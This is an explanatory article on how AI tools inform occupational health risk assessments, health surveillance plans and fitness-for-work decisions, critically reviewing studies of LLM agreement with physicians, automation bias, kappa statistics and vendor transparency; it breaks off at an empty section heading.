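# Transparency and professional responsibility when AI informs occupational health decisions

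## Health and safety decisions at work and the people who make them

Occupational health and safety is the field that aims to prevent injuries and illnesses caused by work. Employers have the main legal duty to do this, but most don't know enough about toxic dust, noise or heart disease to meet it alone, so they hire or consult specialists. Much of the specialists' work involves three kinds of decisions. A workplace risk assessment identifies hazards, the risks they pose and the measures against them. A health surveillance plan sets workers' periodic medical checks according to those hazards. A fitness-for-work decision determines whether a particular person can safely do a particular job.

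AI tools can now inform all three decisions. A tool here is any AI system whose output feeds into one of them, from a numerical risk score to a large language model (LLM), which is an AI model that is trained on text and can read documents and write answers. *Application of large language models as decision support tools in occupational health* (Vella, Senia and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM's answers with a doctor's on each decision for one Italian site. About 200 people work there, designing, building and maintaining electrical networks. The site is a good running example because all three decisions affect the same workers.

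### The workplace risk assessment

A risk assessment draws on a walk through the site, lists of machines and tasks, the data sheets that come with chemicals, accident records, measurements, and what workers report. A safety professional, who is qualified to identify workplace hazards and advise the employer on controlling them, usually compiles this material. An industrial hygienist (in Europe more often called an occupational hygienist) measures exposures, such as how loud a workshop is and for how many hours a day. The occupational physician, a doctor who assesses how work affects health and whether a worker can safely do a job, explains what the hazards do to the body. The employer adopts the finished document and is responsible for it.

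That document lists the hazards of each job, rates them and names the measures against them. At the Italian site it covered eight job categories. Electricians faced hazards including falls from height, noise, dust, hand and arm vibration and chemical agents, while office staff faced screen work, poor lighting and psychosocial strain. When the LLM worked through twelve questions set by the researchers, it found no measurements of noise or vibration, no schedule for updates and no full record that anyone had consulted the workers. A noise rating made without measurements is an estimate, and everyone who later uses the document is relying on that estimate.

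When the assessment misses a hazard, everyone in that job is endangered, and nobody plans medical checks for the exposure. Overstating a risk also does harm. If the assessment wrongly rates a job as too dangerous for pregnant women or people with back trouble, the whole group loses access to that work before a doctor has examined any of them.

### The health surveillance plan

The occupational physician bases the surveillance plan on the risk assessment, legal rules that prescribe certain tests, and medical knowledge about which tests detect harm early. The plan lists the examinations for each job and their frequency. For the electricians at the Italian site, it included a general medical examination, hearing and lung function tests, and a musculoskeletal examination. The physician also added a test of tetanus immunity, and alcohol screening because electricians work more than two metres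 above the ground.

Health surveillance is the main part of the job for most occupational physicians in Europe. *Occupational Medicine in the EU*, a discussion paper from the European Union's agency for safety and health at work (EU-OSHA), draws on an early 2025 survey of national occupational medicine associations in 22 countries. Of the 20 that ranked the physician's functions by time spent, 14 put health surveillance first. Unlike most patients, the people these physicians examine are usually well and attend because the law requires it.

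A worker who isn't given a hearing test may learn of the damage only when it is severe, and hearing lost to noise does not come back. Leaving out the test also puts colleagues at risk, because an abnormal result in one person can be the first sign of a hazard that the risk assessment missed. An unnecessary test can also do harm if it reveals something irrelevant to the job and so raises doubt about someone who was working safely. Drug and alcohol tests intrude on private life, and a positive result can end a career.

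### The fitness-for-work decision

The physician reaches a judgement by considering the examination results, the worker's medical history, the demands of the job and sometimes reports from the doctors treating the worker. In Italy, the designated occupational physician holds final medico-legal responsibility for that judgement. Other countries divide the work differently, and in the United Kingdom occupational health nurses do some tasks that doctors do elsewhere.

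Vella and colleagues used the four categories of Italian practice: fit, fit with limitations, fit with prescriptions, and unfit. A limitation excludes part of the job, such as night shifts or lifting above a certain weight. A prescription sets a condition, such as wearing corrective lenses. The employer receives this verdict, but the diagnosis behind it is in principle confidential.

A physician who clears an electrician with uncontrolled seizures to work on a pylon may expose that person to a fatal fall. Wrongly declaring a capable electrician unfit may take away a wage, a trade and any realistic prospect of another job at the same pay. This second mistake could affect many workers. Of the 134 workers in the Italian study, 78 had at least one chronic condition, most often a disorder of the spine or limbs, obesity or high blood pressure. A rule that barred everyone with such a condition would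 have excluded more than half of them. Fitness depends on how the condition and the task affect each other, and according to EU-OSHA, nobody can judge a worker's fitness for a job without understanding the workplace. Some of the associations in its survey nonetheless reported too few resources for extensive workplace visits.

A missed danger may lead to an accident that is investigated and recorded, but a physician who wrongly excludes someone from work may never learn of the mistake. Evaluating a tool only by counting accidents will therefore miss wrongful exclusions.

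### The physician between employer and worker

Occupational physicians owe duties to both the worker they examine and the employer they advise. In the countries EU-OSHA covered, employers pay all or most of the cost of occupational health services, commonly by hiring an outside company that they can replace at the end of a contract. Sixteen of the 22 associations ranked the employer or its human resources department as the physician's most frequent contact. Workers' safety representatives ranked fourth overall.

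The professional associations described pressure on physicians' independence, which professional ethics demand and many physicians no doubt maintain. In Latvia and Poland, employers often choose a service on price alone. Respondents from Greece, Portugal and Latvia reported that some providers carry out large numbers of checks with little clinical value to fill contractual quotas. In Latvia and Portugal, there was growing concern that physicians make more lenient fitness decisions to keep clients. These are the associations' views, not audits of decisions, so they establish that the pressure exists but not how often it changes a decision. The associations complained of leniency, which exposes workers to danger, but an employer that wants to be rid of an ailing worker would press for a stricter decision.

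A shortage of specialists, which 19 of the 22 associations perceived, adds to the strain. EU-OSHA cites one occupational physician per 5,000 workers as a reasonable ratio for richer countries. According to its figures, Italy does slightly better, with 5,300 practising doctors for 24 million workers, while the United Kingdom has 977 for 34 million, or about one per 35,000. A tool that drafts fitness decisions in seconds will appeal most to services that compete on price and have too few doctors, but doctors in those services also have the least time to question the drafts.

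### Changing the work before restricting the worker

Safety professionals rank protective measures using the hierarchy of controls. The best measure is to remove the hazard. The next best is to replace it with something less dangerous, followed by engineering controls that separate people from it, such as ventilation or machine guards. Administrative controls, such as shorter shifts, training and warning signs, rank below these. Personal protective equipment comes last because it protects one wearer at a time, and only while that person wears it correctly.

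The same reasoning governs fitness decisions, where restrictions on the worker are for risks that remain after the work has been adapted. Suppose a warehouse worker with a bad back can no longer lift 25-kilogram sacks. The physician can restrict the worker's duties, or advise the employer to buy a hoist or order smaller sacks. Either change would keep this worker in the job and protect the other workers' backs. The International Labour Organization's convention on occupational health services lists promoting the adaptation of work to the worker among the functions of those services.

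In practice, employers often start at the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. In the Italian company's risk assessment, the LLM found a frequent preference for protective equipment over collective measures such as ventilation, because the researchers had asked about the hierarchy in one of their twelve questions. A tool set up only to sort people into fit and unfit will describe only the person, so its output won't prompt anyone to consider equipment such as a hoist.

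### Three kinds of tool

The oldest kind of tool is the statistical risk score. A developer uses records of past workers to find which characteristics were associated with later injury or illness, then builds a formula that gives each new worker a probability. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 warehouse workers will suffer a disabling back injury in the coming year. The score flags 16 of them, along with 98 (10%) of the other 980. If the employer moves all 114 flagged workers to other jobs, 16 avoid an injury, 98 lose their posts although they would not have been injured, and four unflagged workers still get hurt. A stricter threshold would move fewer workers unnecessarily but miss more of those who will be injured. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the score separates the two groups perfectly, so whoever sets it decides how to weigh preventing injuries against keeping workers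 in their jobs.

Camera and wearable sensor systems monitor work in real time. A common example is a camera with image recognition software that detects when somebody enters an area without a helmet and sends an alert. In *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Occupational Environment, Health and Safety*, a review for the US National Safety Council of 27 publications from 2018 to 2024, Evemy distinguishes such systems from generative AI because they recognise patterns and produce no new content. Their output can be used in a risk assessment as evidence of where people take risks, but it can also go into a supervisor's file on a named worker. Cameras can detect a missing helmet much more easily than the design fault that makes helmets necessary.

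LLMs that read documents are the newest and most general kind of AI used in occupational health. Vella and colleagues gave anonymised company PDFs to the "Deep Research" function of Perplexity Pro, a commercial product that anyone can subscribe to. The LLM reviewed the risk assessment, proposed medical checks for each job and sorted workers into the four fitness categories. The physician, unlike the LLM, had inspected the offices and temporary construction sites, and had looked after the company's workers for more than three years. Evemy warns that LLM output can look authoritative and still be wrong or miss the context, which makes its errors harder to catch than an obviously garbled answer.

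Products also mix these kinds. Evemy describes a virtual risk assistant, tested in Estonian workplaces, in which an LLM supplements fixed rules for assessing ergonomic risk. The vendor that built such a product usually knows far more about it than its customers do. Under the EU AI Act, the body that develops a system and puts it on the market is the provider, and the employer or health service that uses it is the deployer.

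### Four senses of responsibility

The question "who is responsible?" is ambiguous when a vendor, an employer and one or more professionals are involved. Suppose an LLM drafts a risk assessment for a power line repair crew, and the draft omits summer heat. A safety professional approves it, and in July a crew member collapses.

The heat, the omission, the approval and the manager who scheduled the repair for mid-afternoon all helped cause the collapse. Software can also be among the causes of an incident like this.

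A duty exists before anything goes wrong. The employer had a duty to protect the crew, and the safety professional had a duty to review the draft competently. A tool has no duties, so giving it a task leaves the duty with the people who already had it.

Whether a person deserves blame depends on what they knew, could have found out and were free to do. A professional who had a day for the review and skipped it deserves more blame than one whose manager allowed ten minutes and no site visit. In the second case, much of the blame belongs to the manager, although the professional's name is on the form.

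Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It can arise without blame, as when an employer must compensate an injured worker even though nobody was careless. Someone who recklessly approves something can also be to blame but not liable, for instance when nobody is hurt.

When a tool is involved, a person can easily be responsible in one of these senses but not another. Summarising a 2024 journal commentary, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calls for clear lines of responsibility even where nobody can easily interpret how an AI system reached its result. It also acknowledges that employers and safety practitioners would find it burdensome to acquire the skills to verify a system independently. The person who holds the duty may therefore lack the means to fulfil it. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) says safety professionals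 should oversee AI-driven solutions, which gives them a duty. Whether they deserve blame for a particular failure depends on the time, information and authority that the employer and the vendor provided.

### How many organisations use AI

Two surveys from 2026 give the most recent figures for the safety profession, but they measure different things. ASSP surveyed nearly 1,000 professionals between 6 July and 2 August and published the results itself. *ASSP Survey Finds AI Adoption Growing in Workplace Safety* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that 86% placed their organisations in either an "exploratory" phase (discovering and piloting AI) or a "transformative" phase (scaling and integrating it). Two-thirds of that group had started within the past two years. The 86% includes organisations that are only researching AI, which count as exploratory according to EHS Today's *AI Adoption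 Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026), so it is not a usage rate. In a February 2026 white paper, ASSP had described most of its members as still in the exploratory phase.

The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, ran the other survey with Wolters Kluwer Enablon, which sells safety management software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Their report, *The Safety Shift* (2026), covers 1,053 US safety, operations and IT staff, most of them in senior or managerial posts, who completed an online questionnaire in February and March. Of these, 20% reported extensive use of AI in safety programmes, 62% reported moderate or limited use, 16% were piloting or exploring it, and 2% reported no use. Managers were describing their own organisations, and "limited use" may mean little more than help with writing reports. Occupational Health & Safety's *AI in Workplace Safety Moves Beyond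 Experimentation* (2026) adds that adoption varies considerably between industries.

British figures are much lower than American ones. FMJ's *Safety professionals warn of AI over-reliance risk as adoption accelerates* covers a 2026 survey by the training provider Astutis in which one in ten health and safety professionals said they actively use AI. Differences in respondents and question wording probably explain part of the gap.

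None of these surveys shows how many risk assessments or fitness decisions a tool has informed. The medical side appears to lag behind the safety side. In the US survey by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, 50% had digitalised hazard identification and risk assessment, while 35% had digitalised occupational health monitoring. When EU-OSHA's partners asked European occupational physicians to rank nine challenges to their practice, AI came seventh on average, though the Dutch association ranked it first.

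In ASSP's survey, 59% of respondents named the lack of a clear owner, champion or organisational priority as a barrier to adopting AI. In the other American survey, 51% feared that people would rely on AI at the expense of human judgement. (The press release, National Safety Council's *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly* (2026), gives 65%, but in the full report that is the highest figure, found among organisations less ready for AI.) In the same survey, 44% said their organisations plan to use automation or AI to help make up for retiring safety staff, who often have the experience to notice that a draft is wrong.

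## How closely AI output matches professional judgement

Researchers usually test a tool in this field by giving it the same material as a professional and counting how often the two reach the same answer. This agreement shows accuracy only if the professional was right, which is hard to establish for fitness decisions because researchers cannot let a worker do a job against medical advice to see whether harm follows. Agreement is still worth measuring, because a physician who will sign a tool's drafts needs to know how often they differ from the physician's own decisions, and in which direction.

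### The Italian comparison

At the Italian electrical network site, Vella and colleagues compared Perplexity Pro's output with the judgement of one occupational physician for all three kinds of decision. They do not name the LLM behind Perplexity Pro. The physician had more than 20 years' experience and discussed the evaluation with two colleagues, both of whom co-authored the paper.

The tool produced a useful critique of the company's risk assessment. It rated the document satisfactory on three of the twelve questions, partly satisfactory on five and unsatisfactory on four. Vella and colleagues report that the physician agreed completely, but they print only the tool's ratings, so readers can't check the agreement. A safety professional could verify the criticisms, because it takes minutes to see that a document contains no noise measurements.

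The researchers also compared the hazards that the physician and the tool listed for the eight jobs. Agreement, the share of the physician's hazards that the tool also listed, averaged 93% and ranged from 86% for warehouse workers to 100% for office staff and line supervisors. (The 86% looks like an error, since the printed lists give about 95%.) The tool's lists differed from the physician's only by leaving hazards out, and the same was true of its surveillance plans.

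| Job | Workers in the study | Hazards the tool omitted | Checks the tool omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 43 | Climate | Alcohol, tetanus immunity |
| Heavy-vehicle driver | 32 | Climate, danger to third parties | Drugs, tetanus immunity |
| Construction worker | 28 | Climate | Alcohol, tetanus immunity |
| Mechanic | 20 | Climate | Tetanus immunity |
| Technical manager | 5 | Climate | Tetanus immunity |
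| Line supervisor | 3 | None | None |
| Office staff | 2 | None | None |
| Warehouse worker | 1 | Danger to third parties | Drugs |

An average across jobs doesn't show how many workers each omission affects. The five jobs for which the tool left out heat, cold and other climatic conditions employed 128 of the 134 workers in the study. Summer heat can kill people who build power lines, and an assessor can foresee that risk without visiting the site.

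The surveillance plans had gaps in six of the eight jobs, which covered 129 workers. Vella and colleagues conclude that these gaps reflected regulatory interpretation and knowledge of the site "rather than omission of clinically relevant elements". This is hard to accept, because they also report that the physician included the alcohol and tetanus checks to meet national regulatory requirements. A plan that omits a legally required check is defective, whatever the check's medical value. These checks also have medical value, since an electrician who has been drinking may fall, and one who cuts a hand on a muddy site needs to be immune to tetanus. For drug screening, they report only that the physician introduced the requirement.

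Such omissions are easy to repair. An occupational health service can keep a list of the tests that the law requires for each job and check every draft against it, without using AI. The physician's plan may not have been ideal either. Some physicians order unnecessary tests, and comparing the AI's draft with the physician's list couldn't have revealed this because the physician's list was the standard.

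The tool's fitness assessments matched the physician's for all 134 workers. They classed 96 as fit, 27 as fit with limitations, 11 as fit with prescriptions and none as unfit. The limitations concerned lifting (14 workers), work more than two metres above the ground (nine) and shifts (three), which leaves one of the 27 unexplained. All 11 prescriptions were for a follow-up check in less than a year.

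### Cohen's kappa

Vella and colleagues summarise the fitness result with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters because most workers are fit. A tool that classed every worker as fit would have matched the physician's judgement for 96 of the 134 workers (72%), but its kappa would have been zero.

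Chance agreement is how often the physician and the tool would give the same verdict if each assigned verdicts at random, in the proportions they actually used. Both rated 71.6% of workers fit, so they would agree on "fit" by chance for 0.716 × 0.716 = 51.3% of workers. The same calculation gives 4.1% for limitations and 0.7% for prescriptions, so chance agreement is about 0.56 in total. Observed agreement was 1, so kappa is (1 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 1.

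Suppose the tool had classed five of the 27 workers with limitations as fit. Observed agreement would fall to 129 out of 134, or 0.963, and chance agreement would rise slightly to 0.580, because the tool would be classing more workers as fit. Kappa would be (0.963 − 0.580) / (1 − 0.580), or about 0.91. On the scale that Vella and colleagues used, which *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* sets out in full, anything above 0.80 counts as "almost perfect". Yet the tool would have cleared nearly one in five of the workers the physician wanted to protect, perhaps including some who should not work at height.

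Kappa also changes little with the direction of an error. If the tool had instead placed limitations on five fit workers, the score would have been about 0.92. A service choosing a tool should therefore ask for the full table of verdicts as well as the summary figure.

The tool missed none of the 38 workers who had a limitation or a prescription, but with so few cases, the data cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly 8% by the usual 95% standard. A tool that misses 7.6% of such workers would still have a 5% chance of missing none in a group of 38. In a service responsible for 1,000 such workers, that rate would mean missing about 76 people. The study included no unfit workers, so it provides no estimate for them.

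### Whether the files gave away the answers

Two experts seldom agree as closely as this tool and this physician did. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* cites a systematic review of 23 studies from 12 countries, which found low to fair reproducibility in experts' judgements of people's capacity for work. Those judgements mostly concern disability benefits, where cases are probably harder than at a routine check. Doctors also disagree about narrower questions. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of risk. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93 on weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more heavily.

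A kappa of 1.00 therefore needs explaining. The cases may have been easy. If a physician always restricts lifting for workers with a certain back condition, a tool can apply the same rule. Or the files may have contained the physician's conclusions.

Vella and colleagues describe the input as anonymised occupational health records and risk documents. They do not report removing earlier fitness decisions or the physician's notes, so the tool may have seen them. Every participant had worked for the company for at least three years, and the same physician had looked after its workers for more than three years, so their files probably held earlier decisions. Conditions such as back trouble or diabetes rarely disappear between checks, so a tool that copied the previous decision would match the physician's new one very often.

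The 11 prescriptions make the question more pressing because the tool picked out the same 11 people as the physician, although whether to see a worker again after six months or twelve is often a matter of judgement. A follow-up date in the file would explain the match, as would a consistent rule, such as early recall for anyone who has had a heart attack. The published data don't show which explanation is correct.

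Even without any verdicts in the files, the tool relied on information from the physician, who had examined the workers and chosen their tests. If the company had followed the tool's own surveillance plan, the files would have contained no alcohol or drug results. The study tested the three decisions separately, so it does not show how errors would build up if a service used the tool for all three in turn.

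The setting also limits how widely the result applies. The study covered one company, and every participant was a man, so none of the fitness decisions involved pregnancy. Of about 200 workers, 46 did not consent and 20 had been there less than three years. Those 20 would have been the best test, because their files held the fewest earlier decisions. Vella and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only men at one company, that the tool was given only documents, and that they did not measure agreement between several independent physicians. But one physician's files cannot justify their conclusion that an LLM "can reliably support" standardised decisions. A better test would remove earlier decisions from the files, have several physicians decide independently, and include people whom they find unfit.

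### Looking up facts and making decisions

A professional will usually read the tool's answer and then decide, so how the two work together matters more than the tool alone. Early research did not test the two together. *ChatGPT in Occupational Medicine* (Padovan, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with a version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3.5, without internet access. *Comparison of ChatGPT and Internet Research for Clinical Research and Decision-Making* (Weuthen, Otte and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial of people using a tool.

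Fifty-six doctors and medical students in Germany, five of whom worked in occupational medicine, were recruited for a study in spring 2024. Each worked through up to three cases of occupational lung disease, all based on real patients. Twenty-seven, chosen by a weighted coin toss, were given a chat window running OpenAI's gpt-4-0125-preview. The other 29 used whatever they normally would, mainly Google and the medical website DocCheck.

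The chat group was better at collecting facts. In one case, about a gardener with asbestos-related changes in the lining of the lungs, both groups had to name three hazardous substances that can cause such changes. The chat group named 2.5 correctly on average, compared with 1.8 in the other group. The chat group also named more of the right diagnostic steps in a case of allergy from metal plating.

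Chat users were worse than people who had done their own research at deciding what to do about the gardener. Only 7 of 22 chat users correctly chose to report a suspected occupational disease, compared with 14 of 19 in the other group. In the case of a dental technician with beryllium disease, 1 of 15 chat users found the right entry in the German list of occupational diseases, compared with 7 of 13 in the other group. The model's output regularly stated that none of the options was correct, and it included sources that did not exist. In the metal-plating case, most people in both groups correctly chose to report.

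Weuthen and colleagues suggest that the model's definite yes or no discouraged people from weighing the question themselves. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. The chat users also became more confident in their own knowledge of occupational medicine. The average grade they gave themselves improved from 3.9 to 3.4 on the German school scale, where 1 is best, while the other group's barely changed.

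Part of the gap may be due to inexperience, since 78% of the chat group were students, compared with 52% of the other group. Half of the participants had also dropped out by the third case. The model is old, and a current one would probably be more accurate about the German list. The method still applies to newer tools. If Weuthen and colleagues had scored only the facts people found, they would have recommended the chat window, and the gardener's case would have gone unreported more often.

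### Recognising hazards

By 2024, LLMs already did well on written tests of workplace safety knowledge. In *Responsible AI in Construction Safety*, Sammour, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested two OpenAI models on 385 multiple-choice questions from American safety certification exams. GPT-3.5 answered 73.8% correctly and GPT-4o 84.6%, both above the examining board's benchmark. Changing the wording and format of the prompt moved GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 7.9 percentage points, so two safety professionals using the same model may get answers of different quality.

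GPT-4o did much worse at judging photographs of building sites. *Improving Construction Site Safety with Large Language Models* (La Fata, Barone and Cammarata, 2026) tested it on 102 images, half from Google and half from sites in Sicily. Four experts, each with 30 years in the field, rated the danger in every image. An image counted as hazardous if the experts' average rating was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same cut-off applied to the model's scores. GPT-4o missed 28 of the 92 hazardous images (30%) and raised false alarms on four of the other ten.

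This gives an accuracy of 69%, but calling every image hazardous would have scored 90%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published ratings, is only about 0.14.

La Fata and colleagues examined some of the images that GPT-4o misjudged. One showed workers without helmets or gloves in the operating area of a concrete pump. The experts saw a risk of crushing and rated the danger at 0.69 on average. GPT-4o rated it at 0.3, and its response cited the workers' high-visibility vests and a site that seemed fairly well organised. In another image, the experts considered that a crane hook might fail or a wooden block might slip. The model gave too much weight to visible signs of safety and too little to what might go wrong next.

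Of the 28 images the model missed, 26 had a score of exactly 0.3, so lowering its cut-off from 0.4 to 0.3 would have caught them. But the model would then have flagged 99 of the 102 images, and a supervisor would have learned little from a flag.

AI models can also have difficulty interpreting measurements. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave 60 scenarios to five models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B. When one sensor reading exceeded its safety limit, the models scored between 0.975 and 1. When several readings were high but each remained below its limit, scores fell to between 0 and 0.208 on one measure and between 0 and 0.592 on another. None of the models was dependable in these scenarios.

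Industrial hygienists watch for combined exposures. If two solvents harm the same organ and each is at 60% of its limit, the usual rule is to add the percentages, and the total of 120% is too high. A tool that checks each solvent only against its own limit will report both exposures as acceptable.

Some safety analysis methods examine how the parts of a system affect each other. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who or what controls a process and identifies how each control action could become unsafe, for example by coming too late. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes the activities that make up everyday work and identifies how ordinary variations in them could combine into an accident. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini (versions not specified in the abstract) carry out both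 analyses alone. ChatGPT gave fuller answers, but both tools failed to reason about the system as a whole or to build on their own earlier answers.

The results look better when an analyst stays involved. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used an early ChatGPT to apply STPA to a car's emergency brake and to a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention, but that a carefully designed collaboration might outperform experts. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, questioned ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later Gemini) step by step on examples from healthcare and aviation, and also thought they might help analysts. La Fata and colleagues cite a study in which, as in the German trial, people made longer lists with the tool's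 help. Civil engineering students who used ChatGPT 3.5 while reviewing building designs identified about 40% more hazards than those who didn't.

### Tools built for one task

The studies so far mostly used general products with little adaptation. Developers can do better by building a system around a model. In *OccuTriage*, Sahu, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied such a system to 2,589 referrals to Heales Medical, a British occupational health company that employs three of the five authors. For each referral, the system chose between a video and a face-to-face appointment, and between a nurse and a doctor.

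On their own, Llama 3.1 8B and a medical model called Asclepius were wrong in 43% to 45% of decisions. The researchers then gave the models reference material on medical terms and jobs, and divided the work among several agents. Each agent looked for one thing, such as substance abuse or a safety-critical job, and the system sent the worker to a doctor if any agent recommended it. With Asclepius, this lowered the error rate to 20%, compared with 25% for human experts. The system sent workers to a nurse when they needed a doctor in 3.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the experts.

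These are small models by current standards, so most of the improvement came from the design of the system around them. But Sahu and colleagues do not explain who decided the correct answer for each referral, or how. If the answers came from the company's own rules, which the agents were built to follow, the comparison favours the system. Choosing an appointment also matters much less than deciding whether someone can keep a job.

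*New Trends in the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing* (2025), a review of 126 studies, describes an LLM system for risk assessment that uses 64,740 construction accident reports to write safety guidance for particular tasks and equipment. Its developers found the guidance comparable in quality to that of experienced practitioners. The review also lists limited external validation among the field's main weaknesses, meaning few developers have tested their systems on data from elsewhere. An employer in another country or industry therefore has little basis for assuming it will get the same results.

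The models in these studies range from GPT-3.5 to others from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a current tool. A better model may well take into account that electricians work in the heat, and may assess a photograph more accurately. But it will still have no information about a hazard that nobody has measured, photographed or written down.

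### Effects on injury and illness

An accurate hazard list protects workers only if someone acts on it, so researchers have to count injuries and illnesses with and without AI tools to find out whether the tools reduce harm. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, searched six databases for quantitative studies that did this. Only two of 1,255 articles qualified, and the reviewers rated one as low quality and left it out of their synthesis.

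The remaining study, a medium-quality randomised trial with 94 participants, tested a chatbot that sent daily exercise instructions to Japanese engineers and clerical staff with neck, shoulder or back pain. After 12 weeks, the share with severe symptoms had fallen from 77% to 33% among chatbot users and from 76% to 67% in the control group, which had only a regular three-minute exercise break. This is a good result for an exercise programme, but the chatbot did not assess a workplace, plan medical checks or judge anyone's fitness for work.

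Jetha and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to recommend widespread use of AI for health and safety at work. They last updated their search in January 2024, so the review cannot cover the LLM products that services have adopted since. About 10% of the articles they rejected after reading them in full were about an AI tool in a relevant workplace but included no measurement of its effect on workers' health.

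The review counted only injuries, illnesses and deaths as outcomes, which do not show whether people were wrongly excluded from work. To find that out, researchers would also have to follow those who were moved or dismissed and assess whether they could have done the job.

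## What a professional can learn about a tool and its output

Because there is so little evidence about outcomes, a physician or safety professional has to judge a tool largely by what the vendor discloses and what the tool displays with each answer. Transparency means giving people the information they need to judge a tool, its output and how it was used. Some of that information describes the tool in general, such as how often it misses a worker who needs a restriction. The rest concerns a single output, such as why the tool proposed a lifting limit for one of the Italian site's 43 electricians. A physician needs both, because even a tool with an excellent record can be wrong about one electrician, and a convincing explanation for that electrician doesn't show whether the tool is right about the other 42.

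### Facts about the tool

A tool's intended purpose determines which tests are relevant. The vendor of a product built to summarise medical records has probably never measured how well it judges fitness for work. In Britain, the purpose also affects whether the law treats software as a medical device. Healey, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Guidance for UK Occupational Health*, warn that a product is probably a medical device if it interprets health data beyond simple transcription, or generates referrals or management plans. They advise services to check for the product in the medical regulator's public register. If a tool that drafts fitness advice isn't listed, the physician should ask why before spending time on its accuracy figures.

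Developers may train and test a tool on people who differ from those it will be used on. *Using AI to Enhance OEHS* (2025), a guidance document from AIHA, the American association of industrial hygienists, describes a study in which seven healthy volunteers lifted loads while wearing motion sensors. Algorithms then sorted the lifts into risk classes, and AIHA concludes that such a system can accurately predict physical exposure risk. But the algorithms learned to reproduce the classes of the revised NIOSH Lifting Equation, an American formula for judging how risky a lift is. The study measured accuracy as agreement with that formula and did not track whether the volunteers were later injured. A safety professional who knows this could use the sensors to screen many lifting tasks quickly, but a physician would not use them to decide whether someone with a damaged back can return to work.

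Error rates are much more useful when the vendor breaks them down by job and group. The invented back-injury score in the first section flagged 16 of the 20 warehouse workers who went on to be injured, or 80%. Suppose it flagged 15 of the 16 injured men (94%) but only one of the four injured women (25%). *Toward Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics in AI for Social Media* (Singhal, Neveditsin and colleagues, 2024), a review that also covers health care, lists measures for such gaps. The equal opportunity difference is the gap between groups in the share of true cases the tool catches, here 69 percentage points. The false positive rate difference is the gap in how often it flags people who would have been fine. Four women are too few for a firm estimate, but a careful physician who saw this breakdown would not treat an unflagged woman as safe.

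Healey and colleagues tell services to check for demographic, geographic, economic and social bias. Occupational health services should also check for bias by job. The Italian tool listed every hazard for office staff but omitted climate as a hazard for most outdoor workers. A service with those figures could use the tool's drafts for office jobs and write the electricians' assessment by hand.

A dated list of data sources lets a safety professional spot outdated advice. AIHA gives the example of a chatbot that uses safety data sheets to answer workers' questions about chemicals. If the chatbot relies on an old sheet, it may recommend a glove that the current product soaks through. AIHA also warns against training a model on text that another model produced, because the new model may then underestimate rare but serious outcomes. As more risk assessments begin as AI drafts, buyers should ask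 whether the training data includes any of those drafts.

A hygienist using a tool that estimates exposures needs the margin of error as well as the estimate. If the tool estimates exposure to a solvent at 80% of its limit and can be wrong by half in either direction, the true level could be 120%, so someone should take a measurement. At 40% of the limit, the same margin gives at most 60%, and measuring is less urgent.

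A tool's known failures are the most practical thing to learn about it, because they show what work a person must do. If a vendor discloses that its product ignores combined exposures, the hygienist can add those up separately and still use the product for everything else.

### What vendors withhold

Many occupational health products run on an LLM that another company developed, and the developer's documentation covers the LLM in general. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), model cards are meant to provide essential information such as known limitations and safety performance. Google's much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A physician can't use these assessments to estimate how often a product will miss a worker who should stay off ladders.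 The vendor that sells the product for occupational health use has to measure that error rate.

Vendors may withhold information because they regard their code and methods as trade secrets, or because they trained the product on medical records they cannot lawfully share. They may also withhold details that could help an attacker. A small vendor may not know what went into the LLM it rents. Some vendors may have embarrassing figures, or may never have collected any. Singhal and colleagues note that closed, proprietary code makes it hard to find out why software produces biased decisions. AIHA cites a 2024 safety index that criticised two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Meta, for resisting independent validation of their safety protocols.

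None of the legitimate reasons for secrecy justifies withholding error rates. A table of missed restrictions by job reveals no code, identifies no patient, and gives an attacker very little. A buyer who asks for one and is refused should assume that the vendor either has no figures or has poor ones. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy, but elsewhere a small health service has little bargaining power unless it buys jointly with others.

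Buyers sometimes ask about data protection but forget to ask about performance. The Society of Occupational Medicine, the British professional body, tells services to find out where a vendor stores their data, who owns the anonymised data behind the model, and whether the vendor can guarantee that data never leaves UK jurisdiction. The answers would not show whether the tool is accurate. Similarly, in the Italian study, Vella and colleagues report the encryption standard and a guarantee that uploaded documents would be deleted within 72 hours, but not when they ran the tool or how they worded their prompts, so another physician cannot repeat the test.

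### When a hosted model changes

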